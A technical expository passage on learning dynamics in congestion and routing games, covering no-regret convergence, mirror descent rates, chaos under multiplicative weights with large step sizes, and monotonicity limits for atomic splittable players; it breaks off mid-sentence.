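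The opposite problem arises when travel times barely depend on load, because the loads can be far from equilibrium even when the travel times are almost equal. Blum and colleagues therefore measure the total excess travel time over the currently fastest path. They call a flow an average-ε-Nash equilibrium if this excess is at most ε. If the total demand is 1, at most a fraction √ε of the drivers can then save more than √ε by switching paths.

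No bound can be proved for every driver on every day, because no-regret rules let drivers occasionally try bad paths, and many drivers might do so on the same day. But no driver need be among the unlucky few every day. On most days, each driver's expected travel time is close to that of the best path.

If the slopes of the costs are bounded, the potential gap does limit the excess. Let total demand be 1, let there be m links with slopes of at most s, and let E be the excess. If a share θ of the drivers on every path moved to the currently fastest path, B would fall by at least

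θE − ½ s m θ².

The last term is there because the fastest paths slow down as drivers join them. With θ = E/(sm), which is a valid share if E is at most sm, the fall is at least E²/(2sm). B cannot fall below its minimum, so

E ≤ √(2sm × potential gap).

With ten links, a slope of 1 and a gap of 0.001, the excess is at most about 0.14.

Blum and colleagues reach their theorem without using the potential. On any link, the delay is highest on the days when the load is highest. The average of load times delay is therefore at least the product of their averages, and the two are equal if the delay never varies. Low regret leaves little room for a difference, so with bounded slopes the delays cannot vary much from day to day. Let s be the largest slope, n the largest number of links on a path, and ε the average regret. Link delays lie between 0 and 1. Then:

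- the average flow is an average-ε-Nash equilibrium if all costs are linear;
- for general costs, it is an average-ε′-Nash equilibrium with ε′ = ε + 2√(εsn);
- for all but a share ε′ of the days, the day's own flow is an average-ε′-Nash equilibrium once ε is below a constant times ε′⁴/(sm⁴ + s²n²).

Standard learning rules need on the order of (log m)/ε² days to bring the average regret down to ε on m parallel links. Under this bound, halving the error of the average flow takes four times as many days with linear costs and sixteen times as many with general costs. The example with jumps shows that the bound must depend in some way on the shape of the cost functions, but Blum and colleagues leave open whether another measure would work better than the largest slope.

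### Rules that settle day by day

Chen and Lu (2016) point out in *Generalized Mirror Descents in Congestion Games* that a flow that is near equilibrium on most days can still be far from it on some very late day. Ruling this out requires knowing more about the learning rule than its regret.

Krichene, Drighès and Bayen (2015), in *Online Learning of Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, identify a class of rules for which the daily flow itself converges. They weight day t by a factor γₜ that shrinks to zero but has an infinite sum, and use the same factors as step sizes. Any rule with vanishing weighted regret brings the weighted average flow to equilibrium, by the argument above. The daily flow converges if the rule also approximates the replicator equation,

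rate of change of xₚ = xₚ × (average travel time − ℓₚ) / ρ,

where xₚ is the share of drivers on path p and ρ is an upper bound on travel times. They call such rules AREP, for "approximate replicator".

Their proof first tracks the potential B. Under the replicator equation, B falls at a rate proportional to the variance of travel times across drivers with the same origin and destination. It stops falling only when the paths in use between each origin and destination are equally fast. This need not be an equilibrium, because a faster path may have no drivers. For example, if everyone is on link B, all drivers have a travel time of 2 and the variance is zero, even though link A is empty and faster.

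Vanishing regret rules out these false resting points. Because the learning process approximates the replicator equation, the daily potential converges to some value, and its average converges to the same value. Vanishing regret forces the average to the minimum, so the daily potential must also converge to the minimum.

The class includes MWU with shrinking steps and a simpler rule that multiplies each path's share by 1 + γₜ(average travel time − ℓₚ)/ρ. *Learning Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games*, an earlier version of the work, simulates both rules on a network with two groups of drivers and three paths for each, using γₜ = 20/(10 + t). The flows can oscillate while the steps are large, then settle at the equilibrium. The paper's result for MWU requires the squares of the steps to have a finite sum, which holds for 1/t but not for 1/√t. However, its lemmas require only that the steps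 shrink to zero and have an infinite sum.

With steps γₜ = 1/t, the bound on weighted regret shrinks only like 1/log T, while with γₜ = 1/√t it shrinks like (log T)/√T. The theorem applies to the whole flow, not to each driver's probabilities. Its conditions hold if all drivers with the same origin and destination start from the same probabilities and use the same rule. The paper leaves open whether drivers can have different learning rates.

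### A rate of 1/T for mirror descent

Chen and Lu allow different learning rates and bound the time to convergence. They study mirror descent, a family of rules that includes both MWU and projected gradient descent, and assume that drivers see every path's travel time after each round. Although each driver reacts only to its own travel times, the combined updates are a form of mirror descent on the convex potential.

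The rate follows from three inequalities. Let xₜ be the shares of drivers on the paths on day t, and gₜ the gradient of B at xₜ, which is each path's travel time multiplied by total demand. Mirror descent chooses

xₜ₊₁ = the x that minimises η gₜ·x + D(x, xₜ),

where D measures how far x is from xₜ. For gradient descent, D is half the squared distance. For MWU it is the relative entropy, D(y, x) = Σ yₚ ln(yₚ/xₚ). Bounded slopes ensure that, for some constant L,

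B(y) ≤ B(x) + ∇B(x)·(y − x) + L·D(y, x),

so the potential never rises much above its tangent. Set η = 1/L. For an equilibrium x\*:

- convexity gives B(xₜ) ≤ B(x\*) + gₜ·(xₜ − x\*);
- bounded slopes give B(xₜ₊₁) ≤ B(xₜ) + gₜ·(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ) + L·D(xₜ₊₁, xₜ);
- the choice of xₜ₊₁ as a minimiser gives gₜ·(xₜ₊₁ − x\*) ≤ L·[D(x\*, xₜ) − D(x\*, xₜ₊₁) − D(xₜ₊₁, xₜ)].

Adding them cancels most of the terms:

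B(xₜ₊₁) − B(x\*) ≤ L·[D(x\*, xₜ) − D(x\*, xₜ₊₁)].

When we sum this over T updates, all the distances cancel except those at the start and the end. The gaps therefore add up to at most L·D(x\*, x₀), however long the drivers continue. With xₜ in place of x\*, the last two inequalities also show that B never rises from one day to the next. The gap after T updates is thus the smallest so far and cannot exceed the average, so

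B(x_T) − B(x\*) ≤ L·D(x\*, x₀) / T.

This bound applies to the flow on day T itself. If drivers with one origin and destination start evenly split across P paths and use MWU, D(x\*, x₀) is at most ln P, which is only about 6.9 for a thousand paths.

On the two links of the running example, L is 2 for MWU, and η = ½ corresponds to a step size of 1 applied to travel times. If 90% of the drivers start on A, the bound is about 1.02/T. The drivers converge much faster than the bound guarantees, with A carrying 1.009 of the 2 units of traffic after two updates, because the potential is strongly curved here. The 1/T rate also covers potentials that are nearly flat.

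Standard regret bounds shrink more slowly, like 1/√T, because they allow costs to change arbitrarily from one day to the next. When everyone uses mirror descent with small steps, the flow and travel times change gradually. If groups of drivers have different learning rates ηᵢ, all at most 1/L, the same proof works with each group's distance divided by its own ηᵢ. The proof needs exact travel times and small steps. Noise adds errors to the inequalities, and larger fixed steps can cause oscillation or chaos, according to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*.

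### Drivers who copy one another

The replicator equation also describes drivers who only imitate one another. Suppose drivers with the same origin and destination meet in random pairs and compare travel times, and the slower driver adopts the other's path with a probability proportional to the difference. Each path then gains drivers at a rate proportional to the product of how many already use it and how much faster than average it is, which is the replicator equation. Fischer and Vöcking used the potential to prove that such a population always approaches a state where all the paths in use are equally fast.

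Imitation alone cannot discover a path that nobody uses, so Fischer, Räcke and Vöcking combined it with exploration. A driver usually samples another driver's path, but sometimes picks a path at random, and then switches with a probability that depends on how much better the sampled path is. Copying makes the sampling adaptive, because drivers are more likely to sample busy paths. This helps in networks with very many paths, where uniform sampling would rarely find a good one. Blum and colleagues say the procedure has "especially good convergence properties", but stress that it is a specific rule designed to reach equilibrium quickly, whereas their own theorem covers any mixture of no-regret rules.

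Fischer and Vöcking also studied drivers who act on stale information. The two links show why a gradual response helps. Suppose a board displays the travel times on A and B and updates them every τ days, and each driver reconsiders once a day on average. If every driver who reconsiders takes the link displayed as faster, the traffic never settles. With daily updates, the load on A ends up alternating between about 1.46 and 0.54 at successive updates. With ten updates a day, it alternates between about 1.05 and 0.95.

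Now let each driver who reconsiders meet another at random and copy the other's link, if the board shows it as faster, with probability α times the displayed difference. If the board was last updated when A had a load of a₀ > 1, the displayed difference is 2(a₀ − 1). At a current load of a, drivers leave A at a rate of

a × (2 − a)/2 × α × 2(a₀ − 1) = α a(2 − a)(a₀ − 1) per day.

Since a(2 − a) never exceeds 1, at most ατ(a₀ − 1) drivers leave before the next update. If ατ ≤ 1, the load on A cannot fall below 1, and the drivers approach the equal split without overshooting. With α = ½, the largest value that keeps the probability at or below 1, the board can go two days without an update. If each link's delay were s times its load, the condition would be sατ ≤ 1, so steeper delays would require more frequent updates or drivers who switch less readily.

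### Monotone games

Convergence does not always require a potential. In a monotone game, the cost vector F satisfies (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all flows x and y. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, call these games stable and describe their defining feature as "self-defeating externalities", meaning that when agents switch strategies, the strategies they leave improve relative to the ones they join. Hadikhanloo, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *Learning in Nonatomic Games, Part I*, note that a potential game is also monotone when its potential is convex (concave in their convention, where agents maximise payoffs), and name non-atomic congestion games as the most important example.

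Suppose trucks climb a hill at their own speed. They delay cars, but cars do not delay them. There are two such roads, A and B, with one unit of cars and one unit of trucks in all. A car's delay on a road equals the load of cars plus the load of trucks, while a truck's delay equals the load of trucks alone. If the shares of cars and trucks on A differ from ½ by u and v, then

F(x)·(x − x\*) = 2(u² + uv + v²),

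where x\* is the equal split. This is positive everywhere except at x\*, so each day's flow has a higher total cost than the equilibrium flow would have had at that day's costs. The average of this difference is again at most the regret per day, so vanishing regret brings the flow near equilibrium on most days. The same argument works whenever the monotonicity inequality is strict for all x ≠ y.

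If monotonicity is not strict, the average flow still converges. For any flow y, monotonicity gives F(y)·(fᵗ − y) ≤ F(fᵗ)·(fᵗ − y). Averaging over days shows that F(y)·(average flow − y) is at most r. In the limit, for every y, the average flow costs no more than y when costs are fixed at F(y). Hadikhanloo and colleagues call this condition the Minty variational inequality and show that, with continuous costs, any flow that satisfies it is an equilibrium.

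The daily flow need not converge when the monotonicity inequality holds with equality. Suppose ticket inspectors want to be on the line that fare dodgers use, and fare dodgers want to avoid them. If one group's gain is always the other's loss, equality holds, and the two groups can keep switching lines forever even though their average behaviour over time is an equilibrium.

Hofbauer and Sandholm prove that play in a stable game converges to the set of equilibria from every starting point under a wide range of evolutionary dynamics. Their results are less general than those for potential games because they require the switching rule to be integrable, in addition to requiring that agents tend to move towards better strategies. Integrability means roughly that the switching rates are the gradient of some function. Potential games don't need this condition because moves that lower costs also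 lower the potential. Hadikhanloo and colleagues also cover FTRL, and give conditions under which the daily state converges to an evolutionarily stable state, one from which small groups of deviators do worse than everyone else. In strictly monotone games, the unique equilibrium is such a state.

### Drivers who contribute unequally to congestion

A test from *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (October 2026) confirms that the roads with cars and trucks have no potential. If a game has a potential, then when drivers move one after another, the changes in their own costs add up to the change in the potential, so they add up to zero whenever everyone ends up where they started. The paper proves that a game has a potential exactly when these changes add up to zero around every triangle of flows, provided that costs vary continuously along straight lines between flows.

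Start with all cars and trucks on B, and move one group at a time:

1. The cars move to A and save 1 in total.
2. The trucks move to A. The early ones gain as much as the late ones lose, so the total is zero.
3. The cars move back to B and save another 1.
4. The trucks move back to B, again for a total of zero.

Everyone is back on B, but the savings add up to 2, so no potential exists. Multiplying the trucks' costs by a constant does not create one, because their savings would still add up to zero. Convergence in this game depends on monotonicity alone.

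Games with unequal contributions can also lose monotonicity. In the paper's main example, electric vehicles choose between two charging stations. The wait at a station rises with the total energy its users need and with the sum of the squares of those needs, because a few long charging sessions hold up a queue more than many short ones. Suppose three vehicles that need 50 kWh each swap stations with ten that need 10 kWh each. The station that the three join now has seven fewer vehicles but a longer wait, and the other has seven more vehicles but a shorter wait. The number of vehicles and the wait change in opposite directions at both stations, so (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) is negative.

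The equilibrium is nevertheless unique. Suppose there were two with different waits, and consider the station whose wait is lower in the first than in the second by the largest amount. Everyone who chose it in the second equilibrium would also choose it in the first, because no other station's wait has dropped by more. The sum of its users' energy needs and the sum of the squares of those needs would then be at least as high as in the second equilibrium, so its wait could not be lower. The argument requires only that waits never fall as either sum rises and that drivers are almost never indifferent between stations.

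Uniqueness does not establish whether drivers would learn to reach this equilibrium. The tangent inequality requires a potential, which this game lacks, and the monotonicity inequality that could replace it is false here. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* proves existence with a fixed-point theorem and computes the equilibrium with a quasi-Newton method, but its theorems do not cover learning. In its simulations, the station with the higher price attracts more vehicles when arrivals are frequent but sells less energy, so the number of vehicles alone would be a misleading measure of how busy each station is.

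## Choosing the step size for a continuum of drivers

Chen and Lu's guarantee that the potential never rises from day to day holds only for small steps. With larger steps, drivers can overshoot the minimum of a convex potential and end up at a higher value on the other side. The next day they may jump back even further. Two parallel links are enough to show when this happens.

### One equation for two links

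Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019), in *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, studied N drivers who all use MWU with a fixed step size η. If a share x of the drivers takes link A, the travel times are αNx on A and βN(1 − x) on B. With these travel times, the MWU update for A's share simplifies to

x′ = x / (x + (1 − x)·exp(a(x − b))), where a = (α + β)Nη and b = β/(α + β).

Here x′ is the next day's share, and b is the equilibrium share, at which the travel times are equal. The number a combines the step size, the demand and how steeply travel times rise with traffic, so doubling any one of these has the same effect on the daily shares.

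The rule is simpler in terms of the log-odds on A:

ln(x′/(1 − x′)) = ln(x/(1 − x)) − a(x − b).

Near b, a small change δ in the share changes the log-odds by δ/(b(1 − b)). If today's share is δ above equilibrium, tomorrow's deviation is therefore about δ times

1 − a·b(1 − b).

If this slope is between 0 and 1, the share approaches b from one side. If it is between −1 and 0, the share overshoots b each day, but by less each time. If it is below −1, the overshoot grows. The equilibrium is therefore stable if a·b(1 − b) is below 2, which means that a is below 8 when the links are alike.

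Substituting the definitions of a and b shows that a·b(1 − b) equals ηT, where T is the travel time at equilibrium. Stability then requires

η × T < 2.

If T is 30 minutes, η must be below 1/15 per minute. At that limit, the odds of choosing a link that was ten minutes slower yesterday fall by almost half today. Drivers who react more strongly will destabilise the equilibrium. If both links also have the same fixed delay, that delay cancels out, and T is only the travel time that congestion causes.

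For these links, Chen and Lu's condition on the step size amounts to a ≤ 4, and drivers never overshoot in that range. The true limit, 2/(b(1 − b)), is at least twice as high. Chotibut and colleagues proved that below this limit, drivers on identical links converge from every start in which both links have some traffic. *Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Routes to Chaos in Routing Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2021) proves the same for links with different slopes.

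### A thousand drivers on either side of the limit

Suppose the travel time on each link equals its load and there are 1,000 drivers. At equilibrium each link carries 500 drivers and T is 500, so the largest stable step size is 2/500 = 0.004. The table shows how the load on A changes when 600 drivers start there.

| Day | η = 0.003 (slope −0.5) | η = 0.005 (slope −1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 600 |
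| 1 | 452 | 356 |
| 2 | 524 | 700 |
| 3 | 488 | 240 |
| 4 | 506 | 810 |
| 5 | 497 | 161 |

With the smaller step, the deviation from 500 roughly halves each day. With the larger step, it grows until A alternates daily between 855 and 145 drivers. The average travel time is then 752 every day, compared with 500 at equilibrium. The Beckmann potential, whose minimum is 250,000, rises from 260,000 at the start to about 346,000 on day 4.

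Chotibut and colleagues proved that, for any a above 8, identical links lead to a two-day cycle of this kind from all but countably many starting points. The swings widen as a grows. With η = 0.01, about 993 drivers crowd onto one link each day, and travel times are almost twice as long as necessary.

The loads of 855 and 145 match the probabilities in the two-agent example of Palaiopanos and colleagues, which follows the same equation with a = 10. In that example, any slight difference between the agents ended the cycle. In a continuum, all drivers face the same travel times, and everyone's log-odds change by the same amount each day, so differences between drivers never grow.

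Existing differences between drivers do allow a larger stable step, though. Suppose half of the drivers start with a 90% probability of taking A and the other half with a 90% probability of taking B. At equilibrium, each driver's probability responds less to a change in log-odds, so 0.9 × 0.1 replaces b(1 − b) in the slope. The largest stable step rises from 0.004 to about 0.011. For identical links, a population is least stable when its drivers have no initial preference.

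### Average flows that match the equilibrium

The log-odds equation also shows what the average flow does. Adding it up over T days gives

final log-odds − initial log-odds = −a × (sum of the daily deviations x − b).

When the share gets close to 0 or 1, the next step pushes it back, so the log-odds remain within fixed bounds. The sum of the deviations is therefore bounded, and their average shrinks to zero at rate 1/T. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the average flow converges to the equilibrium for every a, however large the daily swings. In the cycle above, the loads of 855 and 145 average exactly 500.

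When travel times rise like a power of the load, the average difference between the two travel times tends to zero by the same argument. The average flow can still differ from the equilibrium flow, because raising the average load to a power does not generally give the same result as averaging the loads after raising each to that power.

This is consistent with the theorem that vanishing regret keeps most days near equilibrium, because regret does not vanish in the cycle. A driver who always took A would have an average travel time of 500, so each driver's regret is 252 per day. For linear costs, Chotibut and colleagues found that long-run regret per day is proportional to the average squared deviation from equilibrium. MWU with a fixed step can therefore bring the average flow to equilibrium while total regret grows in proportion to time.

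### Chaos when the links differ

If the travel time is instead 1.4 times the load on A and 0.6 times the load on B, then at equilibrium 300 drivers take A, 700 take B, and everyone's travel time is 420. The largest stable step size is 2/420, or about 0.0048, which is slightly higher than for the identical links. Larger steps can produce behaviour far more complicated than a two-day cycle. When Chotibut and colleagues raised demand in simulations with an equilibrium split of 70% to 30%, a two-day cycle gave way to a four-day cycle and eventually to loads with no visible pattern.

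They proved that any two links with different slopes produce Li–Yorke chaos once a is large enough. A system is chaotic in this sense if it has an uncountable set of starting points in which any two, x and y, satisfy

lim inf |xₜ − yₜ| = 0 and lim sup |xₜ − yₜ| > 0.

The two trajectories keep approaching and separating, as in the chaotic two-agent game described earlier. Chotibut and colleagues also proved that the number of distinguishable histories grows exponentially with their length, even if an observer records only whether A was overused, B was overused or the split was roughly right.

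A short calculation can prove chaos. With η = 0.01 and 50 drivers on A at the start, the loads on A over the next three days are 887, less than 1, and 25. The load is above its starting value after one day and below it after three. Bielawski and colleagues use a theorem that guarantees a cycle of exactly three days whenever this pattern occurs, and Li and Yorke proved that a three-day cycle implies chaos.

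The log-odds equation explains why the pattern always appears at high demand. After three days, the share is below its starting value x₀ exactly when x₀ + x₁ + x₂ exceeds 3b. Suppose b is below ½ and x₀ lies between 3b − 1 and b. As a grows, x₁ approaches 1, so the sum eventually exceeds 3b. If b is above ½, the same argument works with the links swapped. For identical links, b is ½ and 3b − 1 equals b, so no such x₀ exists.

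Under Li–Yorke chaos, most starting points can still lead to regular traffic. In this example, the start with 50 drivers soon settles into a three-day cycle, with about 29, 871 and 0 drivers on A. The average travel time over the cycle is 746, compared with 420 at equilibrium. The uncountable set in the definition may be so thin that a randomly chosen start almost never falls in it. The theorem therefore shows that not every start converges, but simulations are still needed to find out what typical starts do.

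Some games have two stable cycles at once. Chotibut and colleagues found examples in which where the drivers start determines both the cycle they reach and their average travel time.

Chaos also occurs with more than two parallel links, including three identical ones. The proof keeps the traffic on all links but one in fixed proportions, so those links behave like a single link with a different slope. It therefore applies only to flows on one line through the space of possible flows and does not cover typical starting flows away from that line.

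### Steeper travel times

Travel times often rise faster than in proportion to load. If two identical links have a travel time equal to load to the power p, a small shift of traffic changes travel times p times as much, relative to their level. The slope at equilibrium becomes 1 − ηpT, where T = (N/2)ᵖ, and the stability condition is

η × p × T < 2.

*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* gives this condition as a < 2ᵖ⁺¹/p in a July 2026 theorem. For p = 1 the bound is 4, whereas Chotibut and colleagues have 8 for the same links. The bounds differ because the 2026 paper defines a as Nᵖη, while the earlier definition also includes the factor α + β, which is 2 here. Both conditions reduce to η < 4/N, or 0.004 for 1,000 drivers.

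The theorem proves that above the threshold, almost every start leads to a two-day cycle. As a grows, the average cost approaches 2ᵖ times the optimum, because on any given day nearly everyone takes the same link and has a travel time of Nᵖ instead of (N/2)ᵖ. For p = 4 the ratio approaches 16, although the equilibrium is optimal. By comparison, the worst equilibrium in any network with costs of degree p is only on the order of p/ln p times as costly as the optimum. The paper sometimes calls the cycle "chaotic", but its theorem shows that identical links produce a regular cycle.

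Below the threshold, the theorem guarantees convergence only from starts close enough to equilibrium. For steep costs, this restriction matters. According to a formula in the proof, drivers can alternate between shares σ and 1 − σ when

a = 2 ln((1 − σ)/σ) / ((1 − σ)ᵖ − σᵖ).

For p up to 3, such cycles exist only above the threshold. For p = 4 the threshold is 8, but the formula gives cycles for a as low as 6.64. At a = 7.5, if 60% of drivers start on A, they converge to the equal split. If 70% start on A, the share on A ends up alternating between about 96% and 4%, and average travel times are 13 times the optimum. Drivers may therefore not reach an equilibrium even if it is stable, and an accident or a closed road could move them from the equilibrium to the cycle.

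### Other learning rules

Bielawski and colleagues extended the results on linear costs from MWU to FTRL with steep regularizers, meaning those whose slope becomes infinite as a path's share approaches zero. If r(x) is the regularizer on two links, the update becomes

r′(x′) = r′(x) − a(x − b),

and the equilibrium is stable if a < 2r″(b). A regularizer that curves more strongly allows larger steps. For MWU, r″(b) is 1/(b(1 − b)), which gives the earlier threshold. Identical links again lead to two-day cycles when demand is high, links with different slopes lead to chaos, and the average flow still converges to the equilibrium.

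With some regularizers, a stable equilibrium and chaos can coexist in the same game. Bielawski and colleagues built an example with b = 0.61 and a = 3.25, just below its stability threshold of 3.28. Drivers who start near equilibrium converge, but some other starting points belong to a set with Li–Yorke chaos. This cannot happen with linear costs under MWU or several other standard regularizers, because local stability then implies convergence from every start that uses both links.

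Projected gradient descent also overshoots. In an example from *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* with a total demand of 1, link B's travel time is always ⅔. Link A's travel time is ⅔ of its load until the load reaches 0.7, and then rises with a slope of 5. With η = 1, the load on A can repeat the three-step cycle 0.1, 0.7, 0.9, which again implies chaos. At equilibrium, A's load is 0.74, on the steep part of the curve, where stability requires η × 5 < 2, so a step size of 0.3 would be stable there.

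Drivers might also adjust the step size as they learn. In *Chaos persists in large-scale multi-agent learning despite adaptive learning rates* (2023), Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues study drivers who compare the two links' average performance. These drivers take smaller steps when one link has been clearly better, to avoid overshooting, and larger steps when the two seem equal, to explore.

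This rule does not stabilise traffic, because both links look equally good on average even when traffic swings wildly. The measured difference tends to zero, so the step size settles at the value the rule prescribes for zero difference, which is its largest if the drivers follow the reasoning above. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues proved that Li–Yorke chaos persists when the links differ, provided the step size never falls below a sufficiently high floor. They needed a new proof because the three-day-cycle argument applies only if the same equation governs every day. The result does not cover step sizes that shrink to zero or rules that reduce the step in response to the swings.

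If two groups of drivers use different step sizes η, the slope at equilibrium depends on the average η, weighted by each group's size and by how readily its probabilities respond. For the 1,000 drivers on identical links, suppose half use 0.001, half use 0.009, and everyone starts undecided. The average is 0.005, so the equilibrium is unstable, and the drivers with the smaller step size cannot prevent the swings. Chotibut and colleagues proved that the combined flow of two such groups still averages to the equilibrium. According to *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, a 2025 PNAS article by Bielawski and co-authors shows that mixed populations with uncoordinated learning rates become chaotic from general starting points.

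### The dispute over realistic step sizes

Small enough steps restore convergence, and steps that shrink to zero eventually become small enough. The no-regret theorems for a continuum depend on such steps when drivers use MWU. The only dispute is whether real drivers, or independent routing programs, would choose them.

A standard choice is a step size of 1/√t on day t. Applied directly to the travel times of the 1,000 drivers, this rule brings the step size below 0.004 only after 62,500 days, or about 171 years. Theorists usually first divide all travel times by the largest possible one, which is 1,000 here, and this makes the same rule stable from the first day.

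Chotibut and colleagues object that this rescaling hides the problem, because it measures regret as a fraction of the worst possible travel time, which occurs when every driver takes the same road. A small fraction of that can still be a very long delay. With m identical links and costs of degree p, the worst travel time is mᵖ times the equilibrium one. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* calculates that the standard regret bound then needs on the order of m²ᵖ rounds to become small relative to the equilibrium cost, which is 100 million rounds for ten links and p = 4.

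That figure comes from a worst-case bound, and traffic that changes gradually can converge faster. But Chen and Lu's fixed step is slow here too, because it must be small enough to prevent overshooting from any start, even one where a single link carries all the traffic. For MWU this means η = 1/(pNᵖ), which near equilibrium removes only a fraction 1/mᵖ of the deviation each day, or one ten-thousandth with ten links and p = 4. Larger steps would be much faster near equilibrium, but they might overshoot badly after a large disturbance.

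Growth in demand can also cancel the effect of shrinking steps. Chotibut and colleagues show that if the step size falls like 1/√t while demand grows like √t, a stays above the level at which chaos begins. With a fixed step size, growth can destabilise a stable system. For example, with η = 0.003, the equilibrium on the two identical links is stable for 1,000 drivers but not for more than 1,333. Chotibut and colleagues call this limit the network's carrying capacity.

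Bielawski and colleagues also cite experiments in which people's learning rates were much larger than those the standard regret bounds require. They argue that people who care about short-term rewards have reason to react quickly, and that longer delays should make them react more strongly. These experiments are good evidence that the regret bounds do not describe how people learn, but they do not show that commuters exceed the stability limit, which can be far higher than the step sizes in those bounds.

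Chotibut and colleagues also cite simulations in which 20 mobile devices chose among three wireless networks. MWU and a variant of it failed to settle and did worse than simple greedy rules. The researchers who ran the simulations attributed the variant's poor performance to slow stabilisation. Their results therefore support the complaint that cautious learning takes too long, but are not evidence that large steps cause cycles in practice.

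*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* objects that independent, selfish drivers, who respond to the delays they experience, could not plausibly choose the step size that converges fastest near equilibrium. On two identical links, this step size is about 2ᵖ/(pNᵖ), half the stability limit. To choose it, each driver would need to know total demand and how steeply travel times rise.

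But drivers don't need the best step size, only one that works. In the example with 1,000 drivers, the best value is 0.002, but any value from 0.0004 to 0.0036 shrinks a small deviation by at least about 20% per day. Nor do they necessarily need to know total demand. Suppose drivers respond to percentage differences in travel time, so that η = κ/T for some constant κ. The stability condition η × p × T < 2 then becomes

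κ × p < 2,

which does not involve demand. Drivers could estimate T from their usual travel time, although the estimate would be out of date after a sudden rise in demand. They would still need some idea of how steep the costs are. With κ = 1, for example, the equilibrium is stable if travel times are proportional to load, but not if they rise with its fourth power.

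## Large players who can split their traffic

A freight company or an internet provider can divide its traffic as finely as a continuum of drivers can, but it is large enough to affect its own delays. Whether such players learn to reach an equilibrium, and whether there is only one, depends on how sharply delays curve upwards, which routes the players can choose and how strongly they react, not only on their ability to split traffic.

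### Marginal costs and the missing potential

Recall that a splitting player compares links by marginal cost, which includes the extra delay to its own traffic already on the link. If the player has r units on a link with total load s and delay c(s), its marginal cost there is

c(s) + r·c′(s).

As r grows, this marginal cost changes at a rate of 2c′(s) + r·c″(s), where c″ is the second derivative of the delay. Harks assumes that c never falls and that s·c(s) is convex, so this rate is never negative. Each player's problem is then convex, so its best replies to the others form a convex set. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that at least one equilibrium exists.

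The potential derived earlier for affine delays generally does not extend to curved ones, because the players no longer affect each other equally. Extra traffic from another player raises player i's marginal cost at the rate c′(s) + rᵢc″(s), which depends on player i's own load rᵢ unless c″ is zero. Suppose c(s) = s², and player 1 has 3 units on a link while player 2 has 1. Extra traffic from player 2 then raises player 1's marginal cost at a rate of 14 per unit, while extra traffic from player 1 raises player 2's at a rate of 10.

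### A limit on curvature

Without a potential, a convergence proof can still use monotonicity, now with marginal costs in the vector F. The test works one link at a time. Let player i have load zᵢ on a link and change it by a small amount uᵢ, and let U be the sum of these changes. Player i's marginal cost then changes by

c′(s)·(uᵢ + U) + c″(s)·zᵢ·U.

Multiplying by uᵢ and adding over the players gives

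c′(s)·(Σuᵢ² + U²) + c″(s)·U·Σzᵢuᵢ.

The game is monotone if this sum is never negative on any link. The first term cannot be negative, but the second is negative if delays curve upwards and the total load on a link rises while the players with most of that load move traffic off the link.

In the worst case that Harks identifies, one player holds the whole link and withdraws one small unit, while each of the other n − 1 players adds 2/(n − 1) units. The total load rises by one unit, and the sum equals (2 + 4/(n − 1))·c′(s) − s·c″(s). He proved that every n-player game with delays from a given family is monotone, whatever the strategy sets, exactly when each function in the family satisfies

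s·c″(s) ≤ (2 + 4/(n − 1))·c′(s) at every load s.

For a delay of s^d, the left side is (d − 1)·c′(s), so the degree d can be at most 3 + 4/(n − 1).

| Number of players | 2 | 3 | 4 or 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest whole-number degree | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

Adding a fixed delay does not affect whether a function meets the condition, and sums of permitted powers with positive coefficients also meet it. Road planners often model travel time as a constant plus a multiple of the fourth power of the load, which meets the condition for five players but not for six.

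Queues are another example. *Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (Harks and Timmermans, 2018) describes companies that send packets to servers with a mean delay of 1/(μ − s), where μ is the server's capacity. Here s·c″(s) is 2s/(μ − s) times c′(s). The inequality therefore holds for two companies as long as no server can be more than three quarters full. For it to hold with any number of companies, no server can be more than half full.

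A game with three players and a delay of s⁶ can violate monotonicity. Suppose player 1 has the entire load of 1 and withdraws a small amount ε, while the other two players add ε each. Player 1's marginal cost on the link still rises by 30ε, because the added traffic slows the large amount it has left there. The other players' marginal costs rise by only 12ε each. Multiplying each player's change in load by its change in marginal cost and adding the results gives −30ε² + 24ε² = −6ε². This sum is negative, so the game is not monotone.

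### Why a continuum escapes the limit

The condition becomes stricter as the number of players n grows, yet a continuum of drivers is monotone for any delay that never falls. These results are consistent because n counts the players, not their size. In the worst case, one player holds an entire link, however many others there are. Additional players make it worse because they can add the same total load in smaller pieces, which reduces the stabilising term Σuᵢ².

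When drivers form a continuum, each controls a negligible amount of traffic, so the term r·c′(s) disappears from their costs. The curvature c″ therefore disappears from the test, leaving only c′(s)·U².

A similar calculation covers the cases in between. Suppose no player ever has more than a share φ of the load on a link. Then Σzᵢ² is at most φs², and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality U·Σzᵢuᵢ cannot be more negative than −½√φ·s·(Σuᵢ² + U²). A violation therefore requires

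s·c″(s) > (2/√φ)·c′(s).

If the delay on a link with load s is s^d, the game can fail to be monotone only if some player has more than 4/(d − 1)² of the load on a link. This threshold is 44% for d = 4 and 16% for d = 6. If no player ever has more than 1% of the load on any link, the game is monotone for every degree up to 21.

Small players can still violate the inequality on a link that only one of them uses, because that player contributes all of the link's load. But that load is tiny, so when the delay is a power of the load, the slope of the delay is tiny too, and so is the violation.

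### Frank–Wolfe dynamics

Failing a test for monotonicity doesn't by itself show that players fail to learn. Harks connects the two through Frank–Wolfe dynamics, a continuous-time process named after an optimisation method. At each moment, every player finds the strategy that would be cheapest if marginal costs stayed as they are, and shifts its traffic steadily towards it. This target usually puts all of the player's traffic on one route, so it can jump when another route becomes cheaper. The regularised version adds a penalty with weight w > 0 that favours spreading traffic:

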